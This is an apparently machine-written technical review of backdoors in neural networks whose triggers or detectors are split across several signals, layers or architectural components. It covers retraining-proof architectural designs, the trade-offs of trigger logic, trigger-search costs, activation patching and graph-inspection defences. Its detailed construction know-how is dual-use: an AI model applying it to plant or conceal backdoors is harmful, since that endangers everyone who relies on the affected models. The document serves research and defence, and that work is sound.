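# Distributed and Interleaved Triggers in Neural Networks: Backdoors That Need Several Partial Signals at Once

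## Backdoors and the ways a trigger can be split

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret condition is met. Otherwise the model works normally, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. In the simplest cases, the condition is a single mark on the input, and one small part of the model responds to it. Researchers have since described backdoors in which the condition, or the mechanism that checks it, is spread across several places, so someone who inspects any one of them finds nothing wrong. These are called distributed or interleaved triggers, and they include several quite different arrangements that need different checks.

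### How a neural network computes

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constant offsets and applies a simple non-linear function to produce its activations. In symbols, a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i), where a_i is the activations of layer i, w_i is its weights, b_i is its offsets, φ is the non-linear function and a_0 is the input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

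Most language models use the transformer design, whose layers also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes how relevant the other available positions are and brings in information from the relevant ones. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and different heads can pick up different information.

The computational graph consists of all the operations that turn a model's input into its output, such as multiplication, addition and averaging, along with the connections between them. Models commonly share a graph but have different weights, because developers often copy a published design and train it on their own data.

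### A backdoor in a street-sign classifier

The standard early demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the training set and labelled these pictures as speed-limit signs. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures. It classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

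The yellow square is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. The network must contain a detector, which computes whether the trigger is present, and a payload, which changes the output once the detector fires. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) instead uses "payload" for the misbehaviour itself. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's result, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here 89.3%.

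An attacker needs both numbers to be high because, as Khilar points out, an owner would notice if the model became bad at its ordinary task. Average accuracy can obscure a drop in one class. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs offset much of that drop in the average.

Gu and colleagues also describe an attacker's ideal design, in which one network classifies the image, a second looks for the trigger, and a final merging step produces the attacker's chosen output whenever the second network detects the trigger. In their scenario the customer fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add these components. Poisoned training must instead encode the detector and the merging step in the existing network's weights.

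### Where an attacker can put a backdoor

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, lists three places where a backdoor can be planted: the training data, the weights and the architecture. A backdoor planted through the training data also ends up in the weights, since the poisoned examples are no longer present when the model runs. Distinguishing the two is still useful because they require different kinds of access. Someone who supplies data may never touch the model, while someone who holds a trained model can edit its weights directly and leave no poisoned examples to find.

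Further training can weaken a backdoor stored in a network's weights. Gu and colleagues took their American traffic sign network and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The trigger did less damage than before, but accuracy was still only 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 74.9% on clean signs. Discarding the weights and training again from random ones removes the backdoor entirely.

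An architectural backdoor sits in the model's operations and connections, so replacing the weights does not remove it. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built the first one in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They added a connection that carries the raw image directly to a late stage of the network, and put a detector with no trainable weights there. Their first version detected a small white patch, which many ordinary images also contain. The improved version detects a small checkerboard. It computes one score for white pixels and another for black pixels in the same small region, then multiplies them, so the result is large only if both colours are present. A large result sends large values into the later layers and corrupts the prediction.

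On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the best of 50 training runs produced a model with 80.2% accuracy on clean images and 10.0%, the same as random guessing, on images with the checkerboard. The same checkerboard reduced an unmodified model's accuracy from 81.4% to 77.8%. The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise celebrities' faces. Two weight-based backdoors that they tested for comparison vanished, while the architectural one again cut accuracy to chance, though it also modestly reduced accuracy on clean images.

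This first design let the attacker spoil the answer but not choose it, because nobody knows in advance what weights the victim's training will produce. The backdoor also needed a route from input to output with no trainable weights, since training might otherwise cancel the signal. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that a defender can reject any architecture with such a route. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) later showed how an architectural backdoor can detect arbitrary patterns and force a chosen answer, and sorted such backdoors into twelve types.

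The checkerboard detector needs two signals at once, white and black, but one inserted component performs both checks and the multiplication that joins them. A backdoor can therefore require a combination of signals without being spread across several components.

### The survey's definition of a distributed trigger

In their survey, Childress and colleagues describe three patterns for the trigger logic of architectural backdoors. A single-layer trigger is contained in one neuron or one very small layer. A subgraph trigger is one inserted branch, and their example is the checkerboard. In a "distributed / interleaved trigger", the attacker spreads the logic over several layers, heads or even modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images). No component looks malicious in isolation, and only a particular combination of partial signals opens the hidden route. In the survey's diagram of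 an interleaved path, a hidden signal repeatedly leaves and rejoins the model's normal computation, and a different partial signal controls each hop.

Childress and colleagues give three examples:

- TrojanNet, from Guo, Wu and Weinberger's *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020), in which a secret key reorders a network's weights and so reveals a second, hidden model.
- The batch gates of Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, which let one user's request read, overwrite or bias the result of another request that the server processes at the same time.
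- A graph attack, from Chen, Li and colleagues' *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), on models that classify the members of a network such as authors and papers; a new link to one chosen member acts as the trigger.

These may not belong in one category. The category is part of a taxonomy of architectural backdoors, yet the graph attack poisons training data and leaves the architecture unchanged. The definition also mixes parts of a model (layers and heads) with types of input (modalities). It requires that the logic be in several places, that each piece look innocent, and that all the pieces be necessary, but a backdoor can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

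The survey adds that comparing a model's graph with a trusted original frequently fails against such triggers, as does activation clustering, which looks for suspicious groupings in a model's activations. The support for this claim about a whole class of attacks is thin, because the only reference given is the one the survey also uses for activation clustering itself.

### What exactly the attacker divides

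The label "distributed trigger" runs together three different things. Take the stop-sign classifier again.

Suppose its backdoor needs a yellow square at the bottom of the sign and a blue dot at the top, and neither mark has any effect alone. The attacker has split the input pattern, so a defender who searches for one small mark that flips the label may well miss the backdoor. Inside the model, however, a single group of neurons could detect both marks, much as in the checkerboard detector.

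A model that needs both parts is easy to confuse with one that has two complete triggers, where either the square or the dot is enough. The literature often uses one name for both. For example, the review of earlier work in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses "multi-trigger" for distinct triggers in one model and also for components that jointly form a single condition. The two kinds behave very differently when tested, and an attacker who tries to build a model that needs both parts may end up with one that responds to either.

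The best evidence for that comes from federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. Attackers have tried training such models on separate pieces of a pattern. *SoK* (2026), a study of these attacks, compared models trained on the pieces with models trained on the whole pattern. The best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full pattern's attack success rate in the piece-trained models, compared with 19% in the models trained on the whole. In 19 of 60 piece-trained models, one piece alone reached an attack success rate of 80%. Under the study's strict test, no model of either sort needed every piece. Splitting a pattern for training therefore mostly produces several partly working triggers, so testing a defence only on the full pattern does not show whether it works against the individual pieces.

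The second possibility is to split the detector inside the model, which an attacker can do even when the trigger is a single yellow square. *BadNets* contains an early hint of this. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger, but they found none in their street-sign network. Because stickers on signs appear at many sizes and angles, they suspected that this network builds up its detector over several layers, as such networks do with ordinary shapes. They inferred this from the missing filters and did not trace the computation. They also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for visual features) that were active only when the sticker was present, so a defender could look for the trigger's effect there even if the earlier computation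 was spread out.

A detector can be spread across a network without every part being necessary. Khilar disabled blocks of layers in a backdoored language model with 32 layers. No block of four was necessary for the backdoor, though the first eight layers together were. That looks like redundancy, where the remaining parts can still detect the trigger after one is removed. The survey's definition describes the reverse, a detector that fails when any part is missing. Langford and colleagues' interleaved designs come closest to this definition, since they combine several detectors into one. A redundant detector is hard to remove and may be fairly easy to notice, because it leaves traces in many places. A detector that needs every part should be easy to break if someone can find one of them.

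The third arrangement separates the detector from the payload. In the batch gates, the detector sits in one attention head of the first layer, and a separate mechanism then moves data between users' requests. Trained backdoors can have the same division even when nobody designed it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into smaller features, to examine language models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. It found a consistent split between detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour that follows. A defender who has found the part of a model that detects a trigger may therefore still need to find the part that controls the behaviour in order to disable it.

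Separation between detection and effect is, on its own, the weakest reason to call a trigger distributed. Detection has to come before the effect, so almost any backdoor, including the yellow-square classifier, has the two in somewhat different places. The separation matters more when different people inspect the two parts, for instance when one is in the model and the other is in the chip that runs it.

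An attacker can use any of these splits alone or combine them. Whether the survey's label fits TrojanNet, the batch gates and the graph attack depends on what each one splits and whether its backdoor still works with one part missing. The sections on those attacks cover both points.

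## How partial signals combine into one condition

The rule that combines a backdoor's partial signals determines whether the backdoor still works when one part is missing. Suppose the stop-sign classifier's backdoor now uses four marks: a yellow square, a blue dot, a white stripe and a green triangle. Each mark has a partial signal, which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Under an AND rule, the backdoor acts only when all four signals are 1. Under an OR rule, any one of them is enough. An "at least m of k" rule falls between these two, for example by requiring any three of the four marks.

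### Sums and thresholds

A network can compute all these rules by adding up the signals and comparing the sum with a threshold. With four signals, a threshold of 4 gives AND, a threshold of 1 gives OR, and a threshold of 3 gives "at least three of four". *NEWRON* (2021), a paper on making artificial neurons easier to interpret, calls a rule of this form an "M-of-N rule". The method dates back to the first artificial neuron model, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) works through that model's two-input case, where a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. Inputs in the model can also block the output, so a condition can require that a mark be absent.

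Many modern networks replace the hard threshold with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives the AND of k signals as ReLU(x_1 + … + x_k − (k − 1)). With four signals, the neuron subtracts 3 from the sum, so it outputs 1 when all four are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can therefore combine all the partial signals, and its weighted sum with a negative offset is normal in a neural network.

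Multiplying the signals also gives AND, as in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' checkerboard detector. The two methods differ once signals can take values other than 0 and 1. A product is zero whenever any signal is zero, but in a sum a large signal can make up for a missing one, so a sum gives a strict AND only if no signal can exceed 1. If a very bright yellow square produced a signal of 2, for example, the total would reach 4 with the blue dot missing, and the backdoor would act.

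### Clean and faint detectors

The four-signal ReLU neuron is a clean detector because it gives the same output for three marks as for none. Langford and colleagues call a detector perfect if it gives one fixed output for every input with the trigger and another for every input without it. They call outputs that are close to those two values but not equal to them "faint detections". For a split trigger, the important kind of faint detection is a weak response to an incomplete trigger.

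Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve produces this kind of response. Let s be the number of marks present, and let the detector's output be 1 / (1 + e^(−2(s − 3.5))). The output is 0.73 with all four marks, 0.27 with three, 0.05 with two, 0.007 with one and 0.0009 with none. Each correct mark raises the output, so anyone who can measure it can tell a better guess from a worse one, even though the backdoor may act only near the top of the curve. With a steeper curve, where 10 replaces 2 in the formula, the output is 0.993 for four marks and 0.007 for three, so it reveals much less about partly correct guesses.

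An attacker who writes the detector into the architecture can choose how sharp it is. Langford and colleagues turned several faint detectors into almost clean ones this way. Poisoned training gives the attacker less control, because training determines how the model responds to incomplete triggers.

### How rarely the full condition occurs

Suppose each of the four signals fires on 5% of clean images, because ordinary signs sometimes carry stickers or dirt that resemble a mark. If the signals are independent, all four fire together on 0.05^4 = 0.00000625 of clean images, or 1 in 160,000.

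In a test set of 10,000 images, each signal fires about 500 times, but the chance that at least one image contains all four is only about 6%. A tester would need roughly 480,000 images for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor by accident. Counting how often each neuron fires does not help, because it is not unusual for a neuron to respond to one image in twenty.

A stricter rule also makes the backdoor more likely to fail when the attacker tries to trigger it. Suppose the attacker puts all four marks on a sign, but each signal fails to detect its mark 5% of the time, for instance because of glare. The table compares the four possible thresholds, again assuming independent signals.

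| Rule | Clean images on which it fires | Expected number in 10,000 | Fully marked signs on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four (AND) | 0.0006% | 0.06 | 81.5% |
| At least three | 0.05% | 4.8 | 98.6% |
| At least two | 1.4% | 140 | 99.95% |
| At least one (OR) | 18.5% | 1,855 | 99.999% |

Requiring "all four" instead of "at least three" makes accidental activations 77 times rarer, but the attack then fails on almost a fifth of the signs the attacker has prepared. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack on language models that places trigger words in different components of a prompt. Because the backdoor needs every word, this arrangement "sharply reduces accidental activations".

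Even under the strict rule, a service that processed ten million images a day would trigger the backdoor by accident about 62 times daily. Monitoring a model in use can therefore reveal cases that testing before release would almost certainly miss, provided that someone notices a few dozen strange labels among the ordinary mistakes.

### When the signals are correlated

The figure of 1 in 160,000 assumes that the four signals are independent. If they always fire together, and each still fires on 5% of images, then the full condition is also met on 5% of images. That is 500 images in 10,000, compared with an average of 0.06 if the signals were independent.

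Milder correlation also makes accidental activations much more common. Suppose 5% of the signs stand in a district where people put stickers on everything, and each signal fires on half of the signs there and about 2.6% of signs elsewhere, so that its overall rate remains 5%. All four signals then coincide on about 1 image in 320, which is 500 times as often as under independence. The test set would contain about 31 accidental activations. Each signal's individual count would stay the same, but each pair of signals would coincide on about 132 images instead of 25.

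Correlation can also make the full condition rarer. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes backdoors that combine a planted mark with an ordinary feature of the scene. In one, a blue T-shirt hides its wearer from a network that detects people, but only in the rain. People presumably wear fewer T-shirts when it rains, so multiplying the share of people in blue T-shirts by the share of rainy days would overestimate how often the two occur together by chance.

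Testing signals in pairs is better than testing them singly, but it can still miss a dependence among three. Suppose two independent signals each fire on half of inputs, and a third fires exactly when one of them fires and the other does not. The third also fires on half of inputs, and any two of the three fire together on a quarter, just as independent signals would. But all three never fire together, while a defender who tested only pairs for independence would expect them to do so on one input in eight.

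### The cost of searching for the trigger

A defender can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear by accident. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and its backdoor needs four secret words in the right order. There are 50,000^4 = 6.25 × 10^18 possible sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years. If the order does not matter, there are about 24 times fewer combinations, which is still too many to test.

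Now suppose each correct word raises a score that the defender can measure. The defender tries every word in the first position, keeps the one that raises the score, and repeats this for each remaining position. Four rounds of 50,000 trials make 200,000 in total, which takes a fifth of a second at the same speed. If the score rises only when at least two words are correct, the defender must first find a correct pair, in up to 2.5 billion trials, and can then find the other words one at a time. If three words must be correct, the first step needs up to 125 trillion trials.

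In practice, part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in a language model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to respond to a trigger of five tokens (the words or fragments of words that a language model processes). They then tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts, using 100 subsets of each size. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. A larger model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, and a third was less susceptible. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated several backdoored models.

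These results are good news for defenders, but they are weaker evidence about strict conjunctions than they may seem, because the five-token backdoor was not designed to require all five tokens. In the smallest model, one particular token was enough, so the rate of about half may mostly reflect how often the random draw included that token. The backdoor in that model was closer to a single-word trigger than to a sum of five partial signals.

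The defender also needs a score that doesn't depend on knowing what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used signs such as unusually predictable output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Even with a score, the team considered searching the whole vocabulary infeasible, so they first prompted each model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looked for the trigger in those fragments.

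That shortcut can fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free outputs from another backdoored model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, which varied the sampling settings 510 ways, so the comparison is not quite fair. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

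Reading the weights may avoid the search. Khilar scored the vocabulary token by token against a small model's weights, without using knowledge of the trigger. The top-ranked token gave the correct word in 8 of 12 cases, and in all 12 when the method averaged over five generic contexts. If each word of a four-word trigger left its own trace in the weights, a defender could find the words separately, even though the backdoor activates only when all four are present. Khilar's result makes this plausible but does not test it.

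Chip testers have faced this kind of search for much longer, because a malicious circuit often waits for several rare signals to coincide. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chip with 150 rare signals, four of which form the trigger, which makes about 20 million possible combinations. An older method switches on every rare signal many times in the hope that the right four will coincide, but on one processor design it activated only 0.2% of the possible triggers. *TroLL* (2023) describes a better approach, which maps the signals that can occur together and switches on as many of them at once as possible. The largest such set that Gohil and colleagues report for that processor has 53 signals, so a single input that switches them all on covers 292,825 groups of four.

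The same idea might help with neural networks, since one prompt can contain many candidate words. But the chip testers had a trusted copy of the design, as well as software that could work out exactly which signals are compatible, and someone who downloads a model usually has neither.

### Testing one part at a time

A defender who already has an input that activates the backdoor can investigate which parts of the model are involved. The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why it matters which run the replacement comes from.

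In a restoring test, the defender runs the model on a sign without marks and copies in the activation of one part of the model from a run with all the marks. If the backdoor acts, that part is sufficient. A removing test does the reverse, copying one part's activation from the unmarked run into a run on the marked sign. If the backdoor stops, that part is necessary.

In a strict AND, removing any one of the four partial signals stops the backdoor, but restoring only one does nothing because the other three are still 0. In an OR, restoring one signal activates the backdoor, but removing one does nothing because the others keep it active. Both tests fail when the rule requires two or three of the four signals, because restoring one is not enough to activate the backdoor and removing one is not enough to stop it.

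| Rule for four signals | Restoring one | Removing one | Signals to restore before it acts | Signals to remove before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four (AND) | No effect | Stops it | 4 | 1 |
| At least three | No effect | No effect | 3 | 2 |
| At least two | No effect | No effect | 2 | 3 |
| At least one (OR) | Sets it off | No effect | 1 | 4 |

Under an "at least m of k" rule, a defender must restore m parts to start the backdoor or remove k − m + 1 parts to stop it. A defender who tests the parts of a "three of four" detector one at a time will see no effect from restoring or removing any of them, and may wrongly rule them all out. Khilar's backdoored language model, whose detector seemed redundant, behaved somewhat like this.

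Faint detectors are easier to study because each part changes the output a little in both the removal and restoration tests. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose running both tests on every connection. Connections that affect the output only when removed belong to AND gates, those that affect it only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that affect it in both tests belong to ADDER gates, which sum their inputs.

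The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task where it completes a sentence with the right name. Cutting two connections of an AND gate did about as much damage as cutting one. Cutting one connection of an OR gate did little, and cutting two connections of an ADDER gate did much more damage than cutting one. These results match the gate types partly because similar tests were used to sort the connections, but the results for two cuts are new. The scheme can't classify a strict "three of four" gate, because its connections would matter in neither of those sorting tests.

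Testing combinations of parts can address this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 17 million groups of four. Removing parts one after another, without putting them back, takes fewer tests. If the detector needs any three of four signals, the first removal leaves the backdoor working and the second stops it. The parts this search identifies depend on the order in which it removes them, as Chen and colleagues point out for OR gates.

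Redundancy in real models is often less complete than in a strict OR, which makes it easier to detect a component's role by removing it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when another attention head fails. In one study they cite, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original head still visibly changed the result.

The restoring test also lets a defender set off a strict-AND backdoor without finding any of the separate signals, by restoring the activations at the point where those signals combine. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which one neuron combines information about the two words. Restoring either word's signal alone does nothing, but restoring the neuron's output brings back the whole behaviour because that output already reflects both words. A split detector also has such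 a point if a single component joins its partial signals. In the language model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, many attention heads read a nine-token trigger and assemble the result at the last position in the text.

The partial signals can also be combined across many neurons instead of in a single one. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of its inputs with far fewer neurons than one per pair, as long as few inputs are active at once. Each neuron helps compute many pairs, and the network recovers the answer for one pair by averaging over many neurons. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that other active inputs can make the same neurons fire, so the answers are only approximate. A detector that spread its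 AND in this way would be harder to find by patching single neurons, though patching the whole layer would still reveal it. The proof shows that such a detector is possible but doesn't establish that training on poisoned data produces one.

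## Interleaved paths written into the model architecture

An attacker who edits a model's architecture can choose how sharp the detector is and where in the network each piece of it sits. Langford and colleagues catalogued these options. Of their designs, the "interleaved path" comes closest to a detector deliberately spread over a network.

### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

Every architectural backdoor must detect the trigger, carry a signal from the point of detection to a later point in the network, and use that signal to change the result. Langford and colleagues classify backdoors by how they do each of these three things.

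Detectors are either constant-based or operator-based. A constant-based detector compares its input with fixed numbers stored in the computational graph. An operator-based detector picks out the pattern using only ordinary operations, such as pooling, which reduces each region of an image to its largest or average value.

The signal can take three kinds of path:

- A separate path runs outside the normal computation until it rejoins near the end. The checkerboard backdoor of Bober-Irizar and colleagues works this way.
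- On a shared path, the detector alters the data that the network is processing, and the alteration travels through the normal layers along with that data.
- An interleaved path passes through some parts of the normal computation and bypasses others.

The goal is either targeted, where the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, or untargeted, where the attacker only makes the answer wrong. Two detectors, three paths and two goals combine to give twelve types, four of which are interleaved.

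Childress and colleagues also present a table of twelve attack types, which differs from this taxonomy although they describe it as an adaptation. The table sorts attacks mainly by whether the attacker gets in through the model's design, the compiler, an automated search for architectures, or a mixture of these. "Distributed / interleaved trigger" is one of the twelve types.

### Following a signal through an interleaved path

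Langford and colleagues sketch an interleaved path through a network with five blocks of layers. Applied to the stop-sign classifier, it works like this:

1. Block 1 passes on the image in a form that the attacker can still interpret. An entry detector checks it for the yellow square.
2. If the square is present, a hidden connection alters the output of block 2.
3. Block 3 processes the altered activations as it would any others.
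4. A relay detector checks the output of block 3 for the alteration. If it is there, another hidden connection alters the output of block 4.
5. Block 5 turns the result into a label, which is now wrong.

The signal therefore leaves the normal computation twice and passes through it in between. A deeper network has room for more relays, and in the taxonomy the number of added components grows in proportion to the network's size. Langford and colleagues consider such backdoors hard to build, because the signal changes form along the way, and potentially very hard to detect.

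In the survey's diagram, an interleaved path is a conjunction, in which each hop needs its own partial signal. Langford and colleagues instead sketch a chain, in which the entry detector gathers all the evidence about the yellow square and the relay detector only checks that the entry detector has fired. They also write that the detectors in an interleaved path combine to form the main one, which could describe either design, but they describe only the chain in detail.

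Activation patching should distinguish a chain from a conjunction. Removing any one part stops the backdoor in both cases, but restoring a single part starts it only in a chain, because that part triggers everything downstream. A defender who has one triggered input should therefore find a chain easier to trace. Nobody appears to have tried activation patching on an interleaved backdoor.

### Why retraining does not remove the backdoor

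Retraining leaves a detector made of fixed operations unchanged, but the backdoor survives only if the detector's signal still has its effect when it arrives. Langford and colleagues give a construction that guarantees this. Let f(x) be the original network's list of scores for the possible labels, and let d(x) be a detector that outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoored network computes

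f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

Without the trigger, this is just f(x). With it, every score becomes 0, whatever the weights are.

Training on images that contain the trigger does not help either. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the error, but if the output is zero whatever the weights are, no adjustment changes the error, so the network learns nothing from those images. The checkerboard design did not guarantee this, because it only added its signal to intermediate activations.

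The guarantee that a backdoor survives retraining holds only if the detector reads something training does not change and its signal acts directly on the output. An interleaved signal passes through learned layers between its hops, and those layers could distort it. Langford and colleagues give no separate worked proof for that case, so the evidence for interleaved backdoors is mainly experimental. The guarantee also no longer holds if someone edits the graph or places new learned layers in front of the model.

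### What the experiments measured

Langford and colleagues built all twelve types into ResNet18, a widely used image network, and trained them on CIFAR-10. Every type reached a 100% attack success rate with no loss of clean accuracy. The costs differed:

| Signal path | Extra running time | Extra lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4.3% to 6.0% | 6 to 9 |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% and 4.4% | 6 and 8 |
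| Shared, targeted | 4.5% and 11,380% | more than 100 |
| Interleaved | 6.2% to 8.0% | 15 to 22 |

The interleaved types are a little slower than the separate ones and need two or three times as much code, which is still very little in a model definition of hundreds or thousands of lines. The slowest, a shared-path design that uses an exceptional amount of memory, made the network more than a hundred times slower, which any user would notice.

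The researchers also trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random starting point. The resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical because the detector never fired on the training images and so never influenced training. A defence that examines only the weights cannot detect the backdoor in such a model.

A detector that responds slightly to clean images could lower the model's accuracy and so expose the backdoor. To measure this effect, the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet18 to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into backdoored versions whose detectors had average errors of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The interleaved version scored 92.97%, 92.96% and 93.06%. The separate-path version stayed at 92.96%, while the shared-path version fell to 90.76% at the largest error. An attacker could therefore add an imperfect interleaved detector to a finished model without an accuracy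 test revealing it. The experiment covered three of the twelve types and measured only clean accuracy, so it does not establish how reliably the imperfect detectors respond to the trigger.

Networks trained with faint detectors in place ended up with different weights from the clean network, but similar accuracy. Noticing this difference would require repeating the training without the backdoor.

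All these experiments used the checkerboard as the trigger. The claim that an architectural backdoor can recognise any chosen pattern rests on a separate argument, which shows how to build logic gates from standard network operations. A more important limitation for split triggers is that the checkerboard is one compact mark. The researchers did not divide the input pattern, disable one hop of an interleaved path, or measure the effect of an incomplete trigger. Their results show that a signal can pass in and out of a network and still reach the output. Only their user study is relevant to whether the pieces look innocent individually.

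### Whether people notice the extra code

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates. In the first part of the study, participants compared pairs of model definitions, with a minute to read each, and chose the one they preferred. They picked the backdoored model in 12 of 36 comparisons. They mostly cited simplicity, coding style and familiarity as their reasons, and the few who remarked on the backdoor's code dismissed it.

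In the second part, participants knew that a model might contain a backdoor and had two minutes to point out anything suspicious. The paper reports a detection rate of 36.66%, usually quoted as 37%. Its table gives the total as 10 of 30 reviews, but the rows add up to 11, which matches the percentage. Elsewhere the text gives 10 of 55, which also counts 25 reviews of clean models. Participants flagged harmless code as suspicious in 10 of those 25 reviews.

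Detection rates varied widely between models. Participants found the backdoor in four of five reviews of one network and four of six of another, but in only one of eight reviews of a third. With so few people and six hand-made backdoors, the average depends heavily on which examples the researchers wrote. The researchers themselves describe the results as anecdotal. They do not break the results down by signal path, so the study offers no evidence that interleaved backdoors are harder to spot than others.

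The researchers gave the same six models to two chatbots in January 2024. When asked directly to identify a backdoor, Google's Bard found three and GPT-3.5 found one. Current models are far better at reading code, so these results probably understate what automated review can now do.

Childress and colleagues cite this study as showing that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed an injected component. The participants were students and doctoral candidates who had two minutes per model. The survey also credits Langford and colleagues with a controlled experiment in which an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after complete retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while a *BadNets* backdoor fell below 2%. The February 2024 version of the paper has no ImageNet retraining and no such figure. The number may come from the 2025 conference version; otherwise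 it has no visible source. The mathematical argument and the CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence that architectural backdoors survive retraining.

### What the detector has to be able to read

Even when an architectural backdoor is split, its detector can only use inputs whose meaning the attacker already knows, because the attacker designs it before the victim trains the network. Langford and colleagues call such an input a "semantically meaningful representation". Raw pixels qualify because a yellow square has the same pixel values whatever the network's weights. The final scores also qualify, since each position stands for a label, as does the output of any earlier network whose weights the victim keeps frozen. Intermediate activations in a newly trained network do not qualify, because nobody knows in advance which of them will respond to yellow squares.

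The interleaved path is probably a chain because a relay detector deep in the network can recognise an alteration that the attacker designed, if it survives the layers in between, but cannot check for a blue dot. The attacker does not know what a blue dot will look like after several learned layers. To require independent evidence at several depths, the attacker would have to give the deeper detectors a readable input, such as a copy of the image, and the extra connections would be visible in the graph. A path of many hops, each with its own partial signal, is therefore harder to build in a network that the victim trains from scratch than the survey's diagram suggests.

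The constraint also narrows the defender's search, because a typical network has only a few places where raw inputs, final outputs or frozen features are available. Langford and colleagues recommend tracing each of these through the graph and confirming that nothing modifies it on its way to the learned layers. An interleaved backdoor may have a dozen relays, but its entry detector must still read one of these few sources, and the relays have no signal to pass on without that detector.

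Another defence removes the readable representation. The defender wraps the untrusted architecture in learned layers, one before its input and one after its output. After training, the entry detector no longer receives the pixel values the attacker planned for. The backdoor is still there, but the attacker no longer knows which input activates it. Langford and colleagues tried this on their own backdoors with very simple layers. They say in one place that it disrupts the backdoors while preserving accuracy, and in another that it partly disables them with a small penalty. They give no figures and did not test the defence against an attacker who expected the extra layers.

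Both defences assume that the victim trains the network. If the attacker supplies trained weights along with the architecture, they can work out what every activation means and put a detector anywhere in the network. Many people download models in this form.

### Inspecting the graph

The most direct check is static graph comparison, in which the defender investigates every difference between the delivered model's graph and a trusted original. Childress and colleagues consider this a good way to find added gates, direct routes from input to output, and operations absent from the source code. They note that it takes few resources but misses subtle or distributed insertions.

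That last judgement is hard to accept for an exact comparison. Spreading a detector over five places creates at least five differences where there might have been one, and the interleaved designs added more code than the separate ones. Splitting the logic may make each difference look more innocent to a human reader, but an exact comparison would still find them all.

In practice, it is hard to find a trusted original for comparison and to account for harmless differences. Langford and colleagues point out that the version of ResNet18 in a major model library differs from both the published design and a popular community version. Compilers, which translate a model into code for a particular chip, then rewrite the graph for speed. For example, a compiler might replace adding 0.3 and then subtracting 0.1 with adding 0.2. A comparison after compilation can reveal many differences, nearly all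 legitimate.

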